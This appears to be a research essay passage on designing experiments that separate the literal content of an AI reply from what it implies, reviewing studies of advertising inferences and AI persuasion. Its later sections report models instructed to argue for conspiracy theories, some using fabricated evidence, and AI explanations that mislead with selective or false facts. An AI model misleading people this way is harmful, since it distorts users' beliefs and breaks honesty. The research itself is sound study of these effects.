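An implicature also depends on what else the speaker could have said. Researchers who model such inferences usually list the alternatives by hand. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models produce them instead. The models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at judging their formal properties. An experimenter could likewise have a language model list other replies the assistant might have given, and then choose the comparison texts herself.

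### Four groups

Researchers can separate the implied part of a belief shift from the rest by randomly assigning participants to four groups. The average credences below are invented.

| Group | What participants read | Average credence |
|---|---|---|
| N, no answer | Nothing | 40 |
| B, blocked version | The reply, followed by "I do not know whether the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets." | 46 |
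| A, actual answer | "No interactions were reported in the manufacturer's trial." | 61 |
| E, explicit version | The reply, followed by "The trial included people taking blood pressure tablets." | 70 |

The blocked version keeps the stated fact but gives readers no reason to think that the assistant knows who took part. Comparing the groups gives four quantities:

*total shift = A − N = 61 − 40 = 21*

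*literal part = B − N = 46 − 40 = 6*

*implied part = A − B = 61 − 46 = 15*

*strength of the implicature = (A − B) / (E − B) = 15 / 24 = 0.625*

The literal and implied parts add up to the total. Here the literal part is all evidence. If an answer stated some of the target claim, the literal part would mix evidence with acceptance, and we could not separate the two using these four groups.

The strength is the rise in credence from implying the claim divided by the rise from stating it. Compared with the blocked version, stating the claim outright raises credence by 24 points and leaving readers to infer it raises credence by 15, so the strength is 15 / 24 = 0.625. The average for the explicit version is only 70 because some readers don't trust the assistant. If they trusted it less, the explicit version might average 58 and the actual reply 53.5. The implied part would then be only 7.5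 points, but the strength would still be 7.5 / 12 = 0.625, because readers would have understood the suggestion just as well and believed it half as much.

One way to arrive at this ratio is to assume that a fraction *q* of readers draw the inference and treat it exactly like a statement, while the others respond as if they had read the blocked version:

*A = (1 − q) × B + q × E*

Solving for *q* gives (A − B) / (E − B). On this assumption, 62.5 percent of readers drew the inference. But the averages would be the same if every reader had drawn a weaker inference. A plot of individual credences may help distinguish these explanations, since a split between readers who drew the inference and those who didn't should produce two clusters.

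The ratio is too unreliable to use when stating the claim adds little. If the explicit version averaged 49, only 3 points above the blocked version, a 3-point error in the actual reply's average would change the ratio by 1. The ratio can also exceed 1, because people may trust a conclusion they reached themselves more than one an AI stated. Researchers should therefore always report the implied part in points as well.

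Converting the averages to odds also shows how much readers inferred from the assistant's choice. For a reader whose credences matched the averages, the literal content would raise the odds from 0.67 to 0.85, and the implicature would then raise them to 1.56, multiplying them by 1.84. By Bayes' rule, she is treating the assistant as 1.84 times as likely to add no warning if the trial included such people as if it did not. Developers can check whether she is right by giving the assistant reports of both kinds of trial and counting how often it adds a warning. If it omits the warning equally often either way, the correct multiplier is 1.

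### Doubts that the added words create

All this assumes that the added sentence in the blocked version only cancels the inference, but it could have other effects. A reader who had taken it for granted that the trial included people on common medicines might start to wonder once the assistant raises the question. She might also suspect that the assistant doesn't know because the trial report doesn't mention such people. Either reaction would lower the average for the blocked version and make the implied part look too large.

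Researchers can measure this by having a fifth group, D, read only the disclaimer, "I do not know whether the trial included people taking blood pressure tablets." Suppose the group's average is 36.

| | Without the disclaimer | With the disclaimer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about interactions | 40 (N) | 36 (D) | 4 |
| Statement about interactions | 61 (A) | 46 (B) | 15 |

The disclaimer lowers credence by 4 points even when there is no implicature to cancel. Subtracting those 4 points from the 15 gives a better estimate of the implied part, 11 points, and the literal part becomes B − D, or 10 points. This correction assumes that the disclaimer creates as much doubt alone as after the reply. It may create more alone, since an assistant whose whole answer is "I do not know" can seem evasive.

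Political scientists use the same arithmetic to find out why a description changes people's opinions. Suppose people rate a Supreme Court nominee differently depending on whether a survey describes the nominee as black or white. They may be responding to race, or they may assume that a black nominee is a Democrat. Researchers can tell some participants which party the nominee belongs to and see how much of the difference disappears. The amount that disappears is the *eliminated effect*, the total effect minus the effect that remains once the researchers have fixed the suspected belief. In the supplement experiment, the suspected belief is that the assistant knows who took part, and the eliminated effect is

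*(A − N) − (B − D) = 21 − 10 = 11*

An eliminated effect can combine two effects. First, the reply may lead readers to think the assistant knows who took part. Second, readers who think so may give the stated fact more weight because it seems to come from a better-informed source. Without stronger assumptions, we can't tell from the experiment how many of the 11 points come from each.

The eliminated effect is also too small if the disclaimer works badly. Readers who skim past it will draw the inference anyway, which raises the average for the blocked version. Others may draw the inference before they reach the disclaimer and find it hard to discard. A small gap between the actual and blocked versions could therefore mean either that the reply implied little or that the disclaimer failed to stop the inference. Placing the disclaimer first for half of the blocked group would show whether its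 position matters.

### Why a correction is not a block

A corrected version, like those in the 1981 study of magazine ads, can't replace the blocked one because readers also learn the truth from it. If its readers averaged 10, the actual and corrected replies would differ by 51 points. Only 15 of those points would be the difference between the actual and blocked replies, and the other 36 would come from readers learning the truth.

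The human ratings that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected are close to a comparison of actual and blocked versions, but many of their cancelling remarks also add new information. In one item, a newspaper passage about research on Fuji apples implies that they keep as well as Granny apples, and the cancelling sentence reports that flaws in the experiments now cast doubt on this. That would make anyone less confident, even someone who had never seen the passage. In another, a speaker who has said that "some" places charge a tax adds that he thinks they all do now. To block the implication without adding evidence about the tax, he could have said that he hadn't checked every place. The drop in ratings after these remarks is therefore an overestimate of how much the original sentences implied.

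### Length, tone and side effects

The disclaimer makes the blocked version longer and more hesitant than the actual reply. Wu and colleagues found that hedged AI responses moved people less than neutral ones, so the disclaimer may weaken everything in the reply, including the stated fact. To check for this, it is safer to test the actual reply both with and without a similar sentence about something else, such as "I do not know whether the trial took place at more than one hospital." Testing it only with the extra sentence could strengthen the implicature, because an assistant that admits ignorance only about hospitals may seem to know about the patients.

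Any change of wording can alter beliefs that researchers meant to leave unchanged. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two texts *information equivalent* if they differ only in what they lead people to believe about the feature under study. They gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons and varied whether the country was a democracy. They then asked about ten other features of the country, including its region, wealth and main religion. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that participants would not treat these features as results of democracy.

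In the shortest version of the story, the word "democracy" changed beliefs about all ten characteristics. Participants thought the democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Asking them to think about the situation in general terms made no difference. Adding facts about the country's alliances, trade and military strength narrowed the gaps on those and closely related subjects but almost never closed them. It had little effect on the gaps for region, religion or oil.

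Like those added facts, a disclaimer is supposed to affect only one belief. Researchers can check whether it changes others by using the decoy claims as *placebo tests*, questions whose answers should be the same in both groups. For the supplement, they might ask how likely it is that the trial lasted at least six months. If readers of the blocked version give a probability 5 points lower than readers of the actual reply, the disclaimer has probably lowered their opinion of the trial in general. Some of the 15-point implied part would then come from that lower opinion rather than from the assistant's silence about who took part.

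Dafoe and colleagues treat every inference beyond the words as a nuisance. An experimenter studying implicature has a harder task because she wants to remove one inference and keep all the others.

### The same words from a different speaker

Experimenters can avoid adding sentences by keeping the reply as it is and changing what readers believe about where it came from. They might tell one group that the assistant failed to answer and that a computer instead displayed a sentence picked at random from a summary of the trial: "No interactions were reported in the manufacturer's trial." This group learns the same fact in the same words, but believes that nobody chose it as an answer to the question.

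If this group averaged 49, the implied part would be 61 − 49 = 12 points. That would be close to the 11 points from the design with the disclaimer, which would be reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses.

Dafoe and colleagues' most successful design also relied on chance. In that version of their story, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. Some participants read that the bullet hit his head and the army then took over, while others read that it hit his shoulder and democracy survived. Because luck decided the outcome, readers could infer less about the country from it, and most of the unwanted differences shrank. In the supplement experiment, chance determines which sentence appears rather than what is true, so readers can still use the fact as evidence about other things but can't infer anything from the choice to include it.

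People don't always accept that chance was at work. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, participants imagined working for a company that allotted subsidized childcare places by lottery. Those who imagined winning a place still formed somewhat different beliefs about the company from those who imagined losing. The researchers suspect that winners assumed there were many places and losers assumed there were few. Experimenters who use a random sentence should therefore tell participants how many sentences the computer could have picked.

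A random choice by a computer also cancels only what the assistant implied. Because whoever wrote the summary decided to mention interactions, a reader may conclude that the researchers must have looked for them in people taking other medicines. That is an implicature too, but the manufacturer is responsible for it. Readers can still make this inference in the blocked version, so the calculation includes its effect in the literal content.

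### Speakers who know only part of the truth

Experimenters can vary how much the speaker knows instead of using random selection. Goodman and Stuhlmüller did this with the word "some" in *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013). Their 50 participants read short stories, including one about Laura, who had received three letters from people who almost always enclose checks. Participants divided an imaginary $100 among the possible numbers of checks, from zero to three. After Laura said how many letters she had looked at and that some of the letters had checks inside, participants divided another $100.

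"Some" is literally true even if all three letters contain checks, but a person who knew that would normally say "all". The researchers describe the listener's reasoning with Bayes' rule:

*P(state, given the words) is proportional to P(words, given the state and what the speaker has seen) × P(state)*

In a simplified case, the four possible numbers of checks are equally likely at first. If Laura has seen three checks, she can truthfully say "some", which leaves three possibilities open, or "all", which leaves one. We assume that she favors each word in proportion to how far it narrows the possibilities, so she says "all" three quarters of the time and "some" one quarter of the time. If she has seen one or two checks, she always says "some". A listener who hears "some" therefore gives three checks a probability of 0.25 / (1 + 1 + 0.25), or 11 percent.

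| What the listener goes by | Chance that all three letters have checks (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25 |
| Only the literal meaning of "some" | 33 |
| "Some", from Laura after looking at all three letters | 11 |
| "Some", from Laura after looking at one letter | 50 |

The first three rows correspond to the no-answer group, the blocked version and the actual answer. The literal content raises the probability by 8 points and the implicature lowers it by 22. An experimenter who measured only the total would see a drop of 14 points and underestimate the implicature's effect.

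Participants bet much as the theory predicts. When Laura had looked at every letter, they bet less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, they did not favor two checks over three. In a second experiment with another 50 people, Laura gave a number instead of saying "some". After looking at two letters, she said that one had a check inside. Participants bet more on one check than on three, but not more on one than on two, because the letter she hadn't opened could have held another.

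Goodman and Stuhlmüller chose situations where the checks were almost always there. If participants had thought from the start that three checks were unlikely, a low bet on three after Laura spoke might have reflected that belief instead of the implicature. Experimenters testing an AI's answer also need initial beliefs that leave room for change.

For the supplement, researchers could tell one group that the assistant had studied the full trial report, and another that it had seen only a one-line summary. Both groups would then read the same reply. If readers expect a well-informed assistant to mention gaps, the reply should raise credence more in the group told that the assistant had studied the full report.

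The last row of the table shows a danger in this method. Changing what the speaker knows can change what her words are evidence of, as well as what they imply. When Laura has looked at only one letter, her remark makes the chance of three checks 50 percent, compared with 33 percent from the literal meaning alone. She can say that some letters contain checks only if the one she opened had a check, which is more likely if all three do. The same may happen with the assistant, because readers might trust a fact less if it comes from a one-line summary. Researchers can check this by asking both groups how likely it is that the trial reported no interactions.

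### Remarks that make no sense

Readers who find a remark odd may revise other beliefs besides the one the researchers are studying. Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), in *Wonky worlds*, asked 60 people to estimate the outcomes of simple events, such as how many of 15 marbles would sink if someone threw them into a pool. Two other groups of 120 people read the same descriptions with a comment from a witness, such as "Some of the marbles sank." One group estimated the number, and the other rated the likelihood that none, a few, most or all had sunk. Because separate people made the estimates without the comment, those questions could not influence the answers given after it.

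Almost everyone expects all the marbles to sink, but after the comment, most people thought that not all of them had. The standard version of the theory predicts that people will still think all the marbles sank, because such a strong expectation should outweigh the hint in "some". Across the 90 situations, each additional object that people had expected to be affected raised the later estimate by only 0.18. After uninformative comments such as "Typical", people's estimates closely followed the first group's expectations, so they had not simply ignored what they knew about marbles.

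Degen and colleagues suggest that listeners who hear something odd decide that the situation itself must be unusual, perhaps because the marbles are hollow. A version of the theory that allows for this cut the squared error for the estimated numbers from 14.53 to 2.15. Another 60 people rated how normal the objects were, and their doubts closely matched the theory's predictions. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, also models the possibility that the listener keeps her view of the world and decides that the speaker is being unreasonable.

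A single word overturned a belief that nearly everyone held, so what an AI answer implies can change beliefs even when the baseline is high. In tests of AI answers, the version that blocks the implicature has to sound like something a sensible assistant would write. If an assistant reports no interactions and then says it doesn't know who was in the trial, readers may wonder why it mentioned the trial at all. If they decide that it is incompetent, they may discount the stated fact too, and the researchers will mistake their distrust for the effect of cancelling the implicature.

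### Remembering hints as statements

Experiments on advertising show that people are poor at distinguishing claims that were stated from claims they inferred. Asking readers to sort an answer's claims this way would be easier, but their reports may be unreliable.

The psychologist Richard Jackson Harris tested this with pairs of short ads for invented products. His *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics* describes a typical experiment with ads for Eradicold, a cold remedy. One version promised that taking the pills would get people through the winter without colds. The other told listeners to get through the winter without colds and then, in a separate sentence, to take the pills. Students heard 24 ads, half in each form, and rated from memory whether sentences such as "If you take Eradicold Pills as directed, you will not have any colds" were true. They often couldn't tell whether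 an ad had stated a claim or only implied it.

These experiments compared the actual and explicit versions of an ad and showed that an implied claim can leave nearly the same impression as a stated one. They had no blocked version and no group that heard nothing, so they can't show how much either claim changed people's beliefs.

In *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength of Inferences*, Harris, McCoy and colleagues (1987) put 16 slogans into a story about driving through traffic. Each of the 103 students saw eight slogans that stated a claim, such as that a medicine "cures the flu", and eight that implied one, such as that the medicine "fights the flu". Later they chose among four versions of each slogan, two that stated a claim and two that implied one. The table gives their average scores as percentages.

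| Slogans students had read | Chose a stated claim | Chose an implied claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 67 | 33 |
| Implied | 45 | 55 |

On this test, students mistook 45 percent of the hints for statements and a third of the statements for hints, although Harris and colleagues write that the second error seldom happened. Guessing would have produced 50 percent for each error, so the students remembered a little about the wording. Another 35 students who took the test without the intervening memory tasks did only slightly better, so forgetting over time was not the main cause of the errors.

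People do no better with a real supplement ad. Murphy, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Clinically studied or clinically proven?*, showed 316 adults an ad for a product that supposedly improves memory and concentration. Depending on the group, the ad described the ingredients as "clinically studied", "clinically proven" or neither. A product can be clinically studied and found not to work. Participants looked at the ad for a minute, spent another minute rearranging digits, and then picked the phrase they had seen from five options, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Of those who had seen "clinically studied", 27 percent chose correctly, compared with 38 percent for "clinically proven".

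Overall, people were more likely to remember "proven" than "studied". They may not have inferred this from the ad, because people who forget the wording may assume it said what supplement ads usually claim. Murphy and colleagues' group that saw neither phrase helps to check this, because anyone in it who remembers "proven" can't have inferred it from "studied".

Confidence doesn't help to sort accurate memories from inaccurate ones. In *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims* (Harris, Trusty and colleagues, 1989), students recognized more stated claims than implied ones but were more confident when they correctly recognized an implied claim. Harris reports that written or spoken instructions about unwarranted inferences didn't change people's answers. Practice at spotting these inferences in sample ads, with each person answering aloud, did make a difference, but it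 would make participants more suspicious readers than the public.

### Inferences that the question creates

Sometimes readers draw an inference only when a researcher asks about it. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, studied incomplete comparisons, which call a product better without naming what it is better than. Readers who were highly involved in an ad tended to complete the comparison as they read. Less involved readers might complete it only when they saw the researcher's question, which made it look as if the ad had deceived them.

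The blocked version doesn't solve this problem. A person who skims the supplement reply may work out what it implies when the researchers ask who took part in the trial. Her inference raises the average for the actual reply and enlarges the implied part, even though she wouldn't have made it in ordinary use.

To look for inferences that people make unprompted, researchers can first ask some participants an open question, such as "What would you tell the user to do?" If readers of the actual reply recommend the supplement more often than readers of the blocked version, the implicature affected them before anyone mentioned who was in the trial. These participants should form a separate group, because giving advice may change the probability they report afterward.

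### Why researchers shouldn't sort readers by their replies

Even if people remembered perfectly, comparing readers who say the assistant stated the claim with readers who say it didn't would not show how much of a belief shift came from what the answer said and how much from what it implied. Random assignment makes readers as a whole comparable with the control group, but not subgroups of readers defined by what they say the assistant stated.

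An invented example in which the reply has no effect shows the problem. Half of the participants are trusting and give the target claim a probability of 60 percent, whatever they read. The other half are skeptical and give it 20 percent, so both the readers and the control group average 40 percent. Afterward, 80 percent of the trusting readers say that the assistant stated the claim, because the claim fits what they believe, compared with only 20 percent of the skeptical readers.

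| Readers who say the assistant | Trusting, out of 100 readers | Skeptical, out of 100 readers | Average credence | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the claim | 40 | 10 | 52 | +12 |
| Did not state it | 10 | 40 | 28 | −12 |

The reply changed nobody's mind, but it appears to have persuaded people who misremembered it and dissuaded people who remembered it correctly. The control group can't be used to correct this error, because its members saw no reply and so can't be sorted by how well they remember it.

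Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against three versions of this mistake: dividing participants by something measured after the treatment, excluding participants because of it, and controlling for it in a statistical model.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller excluded some answers from the main tests in their study of the letters. After the second bet, participants also bet on whether Laura knew exactly how many letters contained checks. The researchers kept only answers where this bet was at least 70 in the expected direction. Judging by the reported tests, that left 44 of 50 answers when she had looked at all three letters, 29 when she had looked at two, and 32 when she had looked at one.

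The exclusions could make the result look clearer than it is. Some people may have heard "some", concluded that not all the letters had checks, and reasoned that Laura must know about every letter. When she had looked at only one or two, the exclusion rule would have removed these people, who had drawn the implicature that was supposed to disappear. The researchers also fitted their theory to all the answers, and it did about as well, but that analysis used the bets about Laura's knowledge to make its predictions. Comparing all the answers in each condition would have been a simpler check.

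Controlling for readers' answers in a *mediation analysis* runs into the same difficulty. Such an analysis estimates how much a treatment changes an intermediate belief and how strongly that belief is related to the outcome, then multiplies the two. Suppose 70 percent of people who read the actual reply think a helpful speaker would have wanted the user to conclude that the trial included such patients, compared with 20 percent of people who read the blocked version. Readers who think so report credences 30 points higher than readers who don't. The product is 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, which would account for the whole implied part if the belief caused the 30-point gap. But only the 50-point difference comes from random assignment. The 30-point gap may exist because people who already believed the claim assumed that the assistant meant it.

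Researchers could instead group people by their answers to a question asked before the reading, such as how far they generally trust AI systems. The reply can't have influenced those answers, but the question might influence how people read the reply. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyze this trade-off formally in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Here, asking a general question about trust before the reading seems less risky than asking it afterward.

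Asking people what the assistant stated is still worthwhile if researchers compare the answers between groups. Suppose 12 percent of people who read the blocked version say that the assistant stated the claim, compared with 34 percent of people who read the actual reply. Random assignment supports this comparison just as it supports the comparison of credences. The 22-percentage-point difference is a second measure of harm, because a person who remembers a hint as a statement may tell her doctor that an AI assured her the trial had included patients like her.

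## What experiments with AI text have found

Researchers have given thousands of people AI-generated text and measured how their beliefs or opinions changed. In several of these experiments, the text was accurate but still pushed readers toward a particular conclusion, as the supplement reply does. But the researchers were studying how persuasive or biased AI text is, not how much readers infer from what it leaves out, so their results provide little evidence about implicature on its own.

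### Arguing for a conspiracy theory with true facts

*Paltering* is misleading people with true statements. Someone selling a car palters if he answers a question about breakdowns by saying the car started perfectly this morning, when he knows it broke down last week. The term usually implies intent, so an assistant that gave the supplement reply in good faith would mislead the user without paltering.

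Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told an AI to promote conspiracy theories and, in one study, to do so truthfully, which gave it a reason to mislead people with true statements. In their first three studies, 2,724 American adults each named a theory they were unsure about. An AI condensed each person's description into a one-sentence claim, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to talk with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued either for the theory or against it. Conversations typically took five to six minutes, and participants rated the claim again right afterward.

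Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points in Study 1 and 11.9 in Study 2, but only 4.6 in Study 3.

Part of that drop occurred because the model sometimes changed sides. In 14.8 percent of the Study 3 conversations that were meant to promote a theory, the model did not argue for it. As it presented accurate facts, it often ended up arguing against the theory instead, and belief in these conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. If *m* is the average rise in the other 85.2 percent, then

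*0.852 × m − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.6*

and *m* is about 7.9 points. So of the 7.3 points lost between Study 2 and Study 3, about 4 came from weaker persuasion and about 3 from conversations in which the model didn't do as it was told.

The remaining rise of nearly 8 points is the best evidence in these studies that an AI can mislead people even when instructed to be truthful. It is not a randomized result, though, because whether the model argued as asked may have depended on the theory, and theories with more true facts supporting them are probably easier to promote honestly. The participants in Study 3 were also about 11 years younger on average than those in Study 2, but they don't seem to have been harder to persuade, since arguing against the theory worked about equally well in all three studies.

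The researchers also used AI models to extract the factual claims from each conversation and score their accuracy. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three studies, about as much as in the rest. False claims don't seem to have been necessary for persuasion. However, a conversation can have a high average score and still contain a false claim that persuaded the person. For example, 15 claims that score 95 and one fabricated confession that scores 0 average 89.

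Some of the theories may also be true. Participants' choices included the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and a person who grows more confident in an unsettled claim hasn't necessarily been misled.

These results don't isolate the effect of implicature, because the AI argued for the target claim itself and participants could accept what it told them. The researchers did classify whether each of the AI's claims asserted the theory or only supported it. They could use these classifications to find conversations in which belief rose even though the AI never stated the theory, but they would be comparing different conversations instead of randomly assigned versions of the same one.

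The studies also had no neutral control group to correct for drift. In Study 3, belief rose by 4.6 points when the AI promoted a theory and fell by 11.0 when it argued against one. If belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's control group, then promoting a theory raised belief by 6.0 points and arguing against one lowered it by 9.6.

### Newer models, and what people would share

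Costello and colleagues later added a fourth study, in which 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations meant to promote a theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory (%) | False claims (%) | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 41 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | 82 | +20.9 |
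| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 89 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 4 | −14.0 |

Of the three models that usually followed the instruction, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief in the theory the most. A comparison of three models that differ in many other ways is weak evidence, but we would not expect this result if persuasion depended mainly on lying. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, which explains why its participants came to believe the theory less.

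Participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude argued for it, that proportion rose by 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though belief had risen by 23 points.

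The researchers see this as evidence against demand effects, because a wish to please them should have affected both answers. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since someone may be willing to move a slider to please a researcher but not to spread a conspiracy theory. The result also means that even a large, real shift in belief may change little of what people say in public.

### Undoing the damage

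Before the session ended, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a second AI. It had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions, and the researchers had told it to rebut each false claim. When participants rated the theory a third time, they typically believed it less than they had at the start.

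This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run such experiments ethically. Belief fell below its starting point, so the debriefing did more than cancel the effect of the first conversation. Participants probably learned facts that counted against the theory, as readers of a corrected version do. They had also just confirmed that they had probably been exposed to false claims, which is a strong hint that the researchers expected their next rating to be lower. Some of the fall may therefore be a demand effect, and only a later survey could show how much of the correction lasted.

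An AI told to rebut false claims is also better suited to undoing lies than to undoing paltering, which misleads people with true statements. The supplement reply contains no false claims, so the debriefing would have to supply the fact it left out.

### Choosing facts and inventing them

In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned readers to articles that differed in accuracy. They used language models to write positive and negative articles that relied on selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. The facts came from mainstream media accounts. The fabricated articles had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the articles built from selected facts.

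This is a better test of whether lying matters than comparing Studies 2 and 3 of the conspiracy experiments, because chance alone decided which kind of article each person read. But the experiment could have missed a small advantage for lying, so a finding of "no larger" doesn't show that the effects were equally large.

The experiment shows that selection matters, but not why. Suppose a company has done five admirable things and five shameful ones, and an article reports only the shameful ones. Each is real evidence against the company. But readers may also assume that a fair reporter would have mentioned anything equally important on the other side, and falsely conclude that there was nothing good to report. This false conclusion is an implicature. Comparing selected facts with fabrications can't separate its effect from the effect of the evidence itself, and measuring an outcome such as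 how readers feel about the company can't show whether they hold the false belief.

### Accurate summaries with a slant

AI text can also influence readers when nobody has asked the AI to persuade them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 people stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

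Participants read either text from Wikipedia or one of three kinds of factually accurate GPT-4o summary. For the default kind, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the others, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). In the table, Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and the last column gives the difference on a scale from 0 to 100.

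| Summary | Average score | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* | Difference on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −2.8 |

Participants gave their opinions only after reading, so asking first can't have distorted the results.

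Shu and colleagues describe the effect of the default summary as a move from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which makes the change sound larger than it is. The average rose by only a fortieth of the scale, from just below 3.5, the midpoint between the scores for "moderate" and "somewhat liberal", to just above it.

The evidence that the default summaries had any effect is also fairly weak. Among liberals, moderates and conservatives analyzed separately, there was no significant difference from Wikipedia. The smaller size of each group could explain that, but a further analysis gave moderate support to the conclusion that the summaries had no effect in any of the groups, which would rule out an average effect too. The evidence for the liberal summaries is stronger, because they shifted all three groups by similar amounts, including conservatives by 0.19.

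The experiment also lacked a control group that read nothing, so the default summaries may have moved readers to the left, or Wikipedia may have moved its readers to the right.

In one respect, this experiment is closer to the supplement example than the conspiracy studies are. The summaries were about events long ago and the question was about strikes in general, so readers had to draw their own conclusion. But the summaries could differ in the facts they included, their wording and their emphasis, so the researchers couldn't tell which of these moved opinions. To measure a misleading implicature, they would also need to ask about a factual target claim, such as "The strikers won higher wages", instead of opinions.

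### Verdicts and reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of an AI's verdict from the effect of its explanation. Their 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Participants could then revise their rating on a slider that started at their first answer, which probably kept some of them close to it.

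Danry and colleagues found that wrong verdicts without explanations increased belief in false headlines by about 18 points on a 0–100 scale (0.71 on the study's own scale). Adding a deceptive explanation increased it by another 8 points (0.32). For true headlines, the wrong verdict decreased belief by 43 points (1.72), and the explanation decreased it by a further 18 (0.72). Based on the regression setup, these figures appear to compare wrong verdicts with right ones rather than with no verdict. If so, they overstate the effect of a wrong verdict on its own.

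The results are also less certain than one would expect from 11,780 ratings, because the regression assumed that the errors in these ratings were independent, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar.

Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The average change in either direction was larger by 0.40 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that participants were right more often than not to begin with, which gave deceptive explanations more room to move them. Suppose a participant rates a true headline 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and always moves halfway toward the AI's verdict. An honest explanation takes her to 4.5, a change of 0.5, while a deceptive one takes her to 2.5, a change of 1.5, even though she trusts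 both equally.

People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and a convincing explanation could have made them feel more knowledgeable.

Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less effective for false headlines, by 0.35 on the five-point scale. Danry's participants saw both the conclusion and the reason for it, so they could notice when the conclusion didn't follow. In the supplement example, the lack of reported interactions also doesn't logically show who took part in the trial, but the reader draws that conclusion herself and has no stated argument to check.

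The AI always stated its verdict, so the experiment can't show what readers would have inferred from the explanation alone. A group that saw the explanation without the verdict would have helped. If the explanation had led those readers to the AI's conclusion, they would have inferred it from the evidence, from the AI's choice to present that evidence, or from both.

The debriefing was weaker than the one in the conspiracy studies. Danry and colleagues told participants that some of the AI's feedback "was simply deceptive". Someone who has just judged 20 headlines can't tell from that statement which of her new beliefs are wrong.

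*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which the researchers varied which side of the argument people saw. Participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct, with 25 people in each condition. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers measured *false trust*, the share of wrong answers among those that a participant accepted:

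*false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted*

Someone who accepted everything would score 50 percent. False trust was very high when people saw only the case for the AI's answer, and lowest when they saw the case for and against it. This suggests that leaving out one side can mislead people even when the verdict stays the same. But two-sided explanations also contain more information, so false trust might have fallen because of the added facts rather than because people learned there was a case against the answer.

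### Does falsehood persuade better than selective truth?

Results so far seem to conflict on whether lying helps a persuader. *Truth Wins* reports four experiments, with a combined sample of 4,607 people and language models, in which messages written to be true were more persuasive than messages written to be false. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) appears to be a later published version of the same work. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) take the opposite view in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, and in the subtitle they call the belief that truth is more persuasive a mistake.

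*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversations with an AI change beliefs. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. Arguments for right answers were more persuasive than arguments for wrong ones only when participants had been very confident in their own answer. When the AI named an answer without a conversation, being right did not make it more persuasive.

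The study also varied the AI's record of giving good advice. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right AI 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the right AI persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. A person who asks about a supplement normally gets no such feedback, because nobody tells her afterward who took part in the trial.

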